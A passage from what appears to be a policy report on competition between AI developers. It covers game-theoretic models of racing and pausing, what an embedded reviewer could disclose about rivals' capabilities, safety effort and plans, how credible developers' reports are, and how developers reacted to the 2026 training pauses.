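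| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety knowledge | Longest deployment delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None: the companies race even if they see everything |
| 6% | About 8 months |
| 7% | About 16 months |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

Transparency matters most in the middle rows. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an embedded evaluator that reported internal progress would shorten the delay. This could make pacing possible where it wasn't before, but not certain, because racing remains a stable outcome at every delay. The conditional pauses discussed earlier had the same weakness.

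An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers when competing companies would stop development altogether. It starts from a January panel at which Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In the paper's model, stopping is permanent and the risk comes only from further development. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops there knows the other will see it and want to stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

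Faster news about a rival can also make competition less safe. If each company thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, quick detection means it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. Both may then wait, although they would have stopped at once if detection had been slower. If detection is even faster, early stopping becomes possible again.

### What a review could reveal and what it could withhold

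A reviewer can publish some details of a developer's plans and withhold others. For example, it could tell developers that a rival is spending eight weeks on safety tests without saying how capable the rival's model is.

| Information | What the models support | What they don't address |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what a model can do now | Revealing it lowers risk if rivals are far apart or small leads matter little, and raises it in a close, decisive race | Whether learning that a rival's model is dangerous makes a developer more careful with its own |
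| Safety effort: testing time, staff and safeguards | If someone can check it, rivals could keep an agreement to be careful | What happens if developers can watch one another's safety work without an agreement |
| Capacity: chips, power and money | No direct result on disclosure | Whether a developer that learns of a rival's large chip order gives up or orders more |
| Intentions: training dates and conditions for pausing | Seeing that a rival has stopped can lead others to stop | Whether an announced plan, which the rival can still change, has the same effect |

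The research on capacity is about how much companies have, not what they know about their rivals' capacity. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving every company more resources always speeds up the arrival of human-level AI, but whether it makes a disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market. A reviewer can't tell from this whether publishing a total in gigawatts would be safe.

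The case for revealing safety effort is clearer. If the same two teams, with public capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, have an enmity of 0.5 instead, the first team wins with a safety level of 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent. On average the outcome is worth 0.2 to the first team and 0.1 to the second. If both promised complete safety and kept their word, the first would still win, and the outcome would be worth 1 and 0.5. But the second team could secretly cut its safety level to just under 0.9, win, and get almost 0.9 instead of 0.5. The promise is reliable only if someone can check it. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements as a way out of the race and warn that secrecy can prevent the trust these agreements require.

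The models seem to conflict over revealing capability. Armstrong and colleagues find that it can be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh want companies to reveal internal progress. A reviewer could avoid most of the conflict by reporting only whether each developer was keeping to an agreed pace. Rivals would then know enough to keep to the pace themselves, and a developer three weeks behind would not find out that it was close.

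Most of these models treat safety purely as a burden, which leaves out two possible benefits of disclosure. One is that rivals can make trades. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue a risky technology. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is within certain ranges.

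The other benefit is reputation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company publishes a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company. He also acknowledges that the method works best for the leader, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

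### When a report is credible

Developers have reasons to mislead a reviewer. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives for disclosing progress, including showing strength and persuading cautious competitors to leave the race. An AI developer could overstate its chip orders for the same reasons.

Bluffing about progress can make a rival speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet Union wanted the United States to think that the American program was too far behind to compete. The United States believed that it was behind and built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might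 have held back if the Soviet Union had proved its claim. That isn't obvious, because the Soviet Union did prove that it could launch a satellite, and the United States sped up then too.

Developers have a different reason to overstate their safety testing. If a developer reports ten weeks of testing but does only four, rivals that trust the report may keep to ten weeks themselves, and the developer gains six weeks on them.

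A report is more credible if an outsider can check it or if lying is expensive. An action can also be convincing if it would cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to any developer. A two-month delay costs a careful developer $60 million, because it would have spent much of that time testing anyway, and costs a careless one $150 million. Only the careful developer will delay, so rivals can infer from a delay that the developer is careful. If the delay cost both $60 million, both would delay and rivals would learn nothing.

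Anthropic, for example, postponed the start of a training run from November by at least six weeks. Amodei disclosed the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date, so nobody can confirm that it moved. But the post also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month on 26 October, and accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

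It is harder to judge how much the delay set back research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the lost time. It also reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. An embedded evaluator could count those moves.

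A joint review could remove the doubt about the original date if developers filed their training schedules with the reviewer every quarter.

### How developers reacted to pauses in 2026

Developers disclosed several pauses and delays in 2026, and rivals' reactions were mixed. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, NPR reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Meta's and Nvidia's chief executives did not accept the calls to slow down, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

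Within a month of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had decided to delay its own training run. It may have been following OpenAI, but Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard for security and alignment and doesn't mention OpenAI's decision. Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it did not stop competing for customers.

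A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a policy of flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Their proposal did not include a matching delay. It may not have been a reaction to the essay's news, because Anthropic had disclosed its delay in its prospectus a month earlier.

None of these cases can prove that disclosing a pause makes rivals slow down or speed up. The developers were all responding to the same break-in, the same political pressure and the same rapid progress, and nobody can know what they would have done without the disclosures. The cases are also few, and they exclude any pause that a developer kept secret. A reviewer with schedules from before and after an announcement could at least establish whether rivals had changed their plans, but would have to ask them why.
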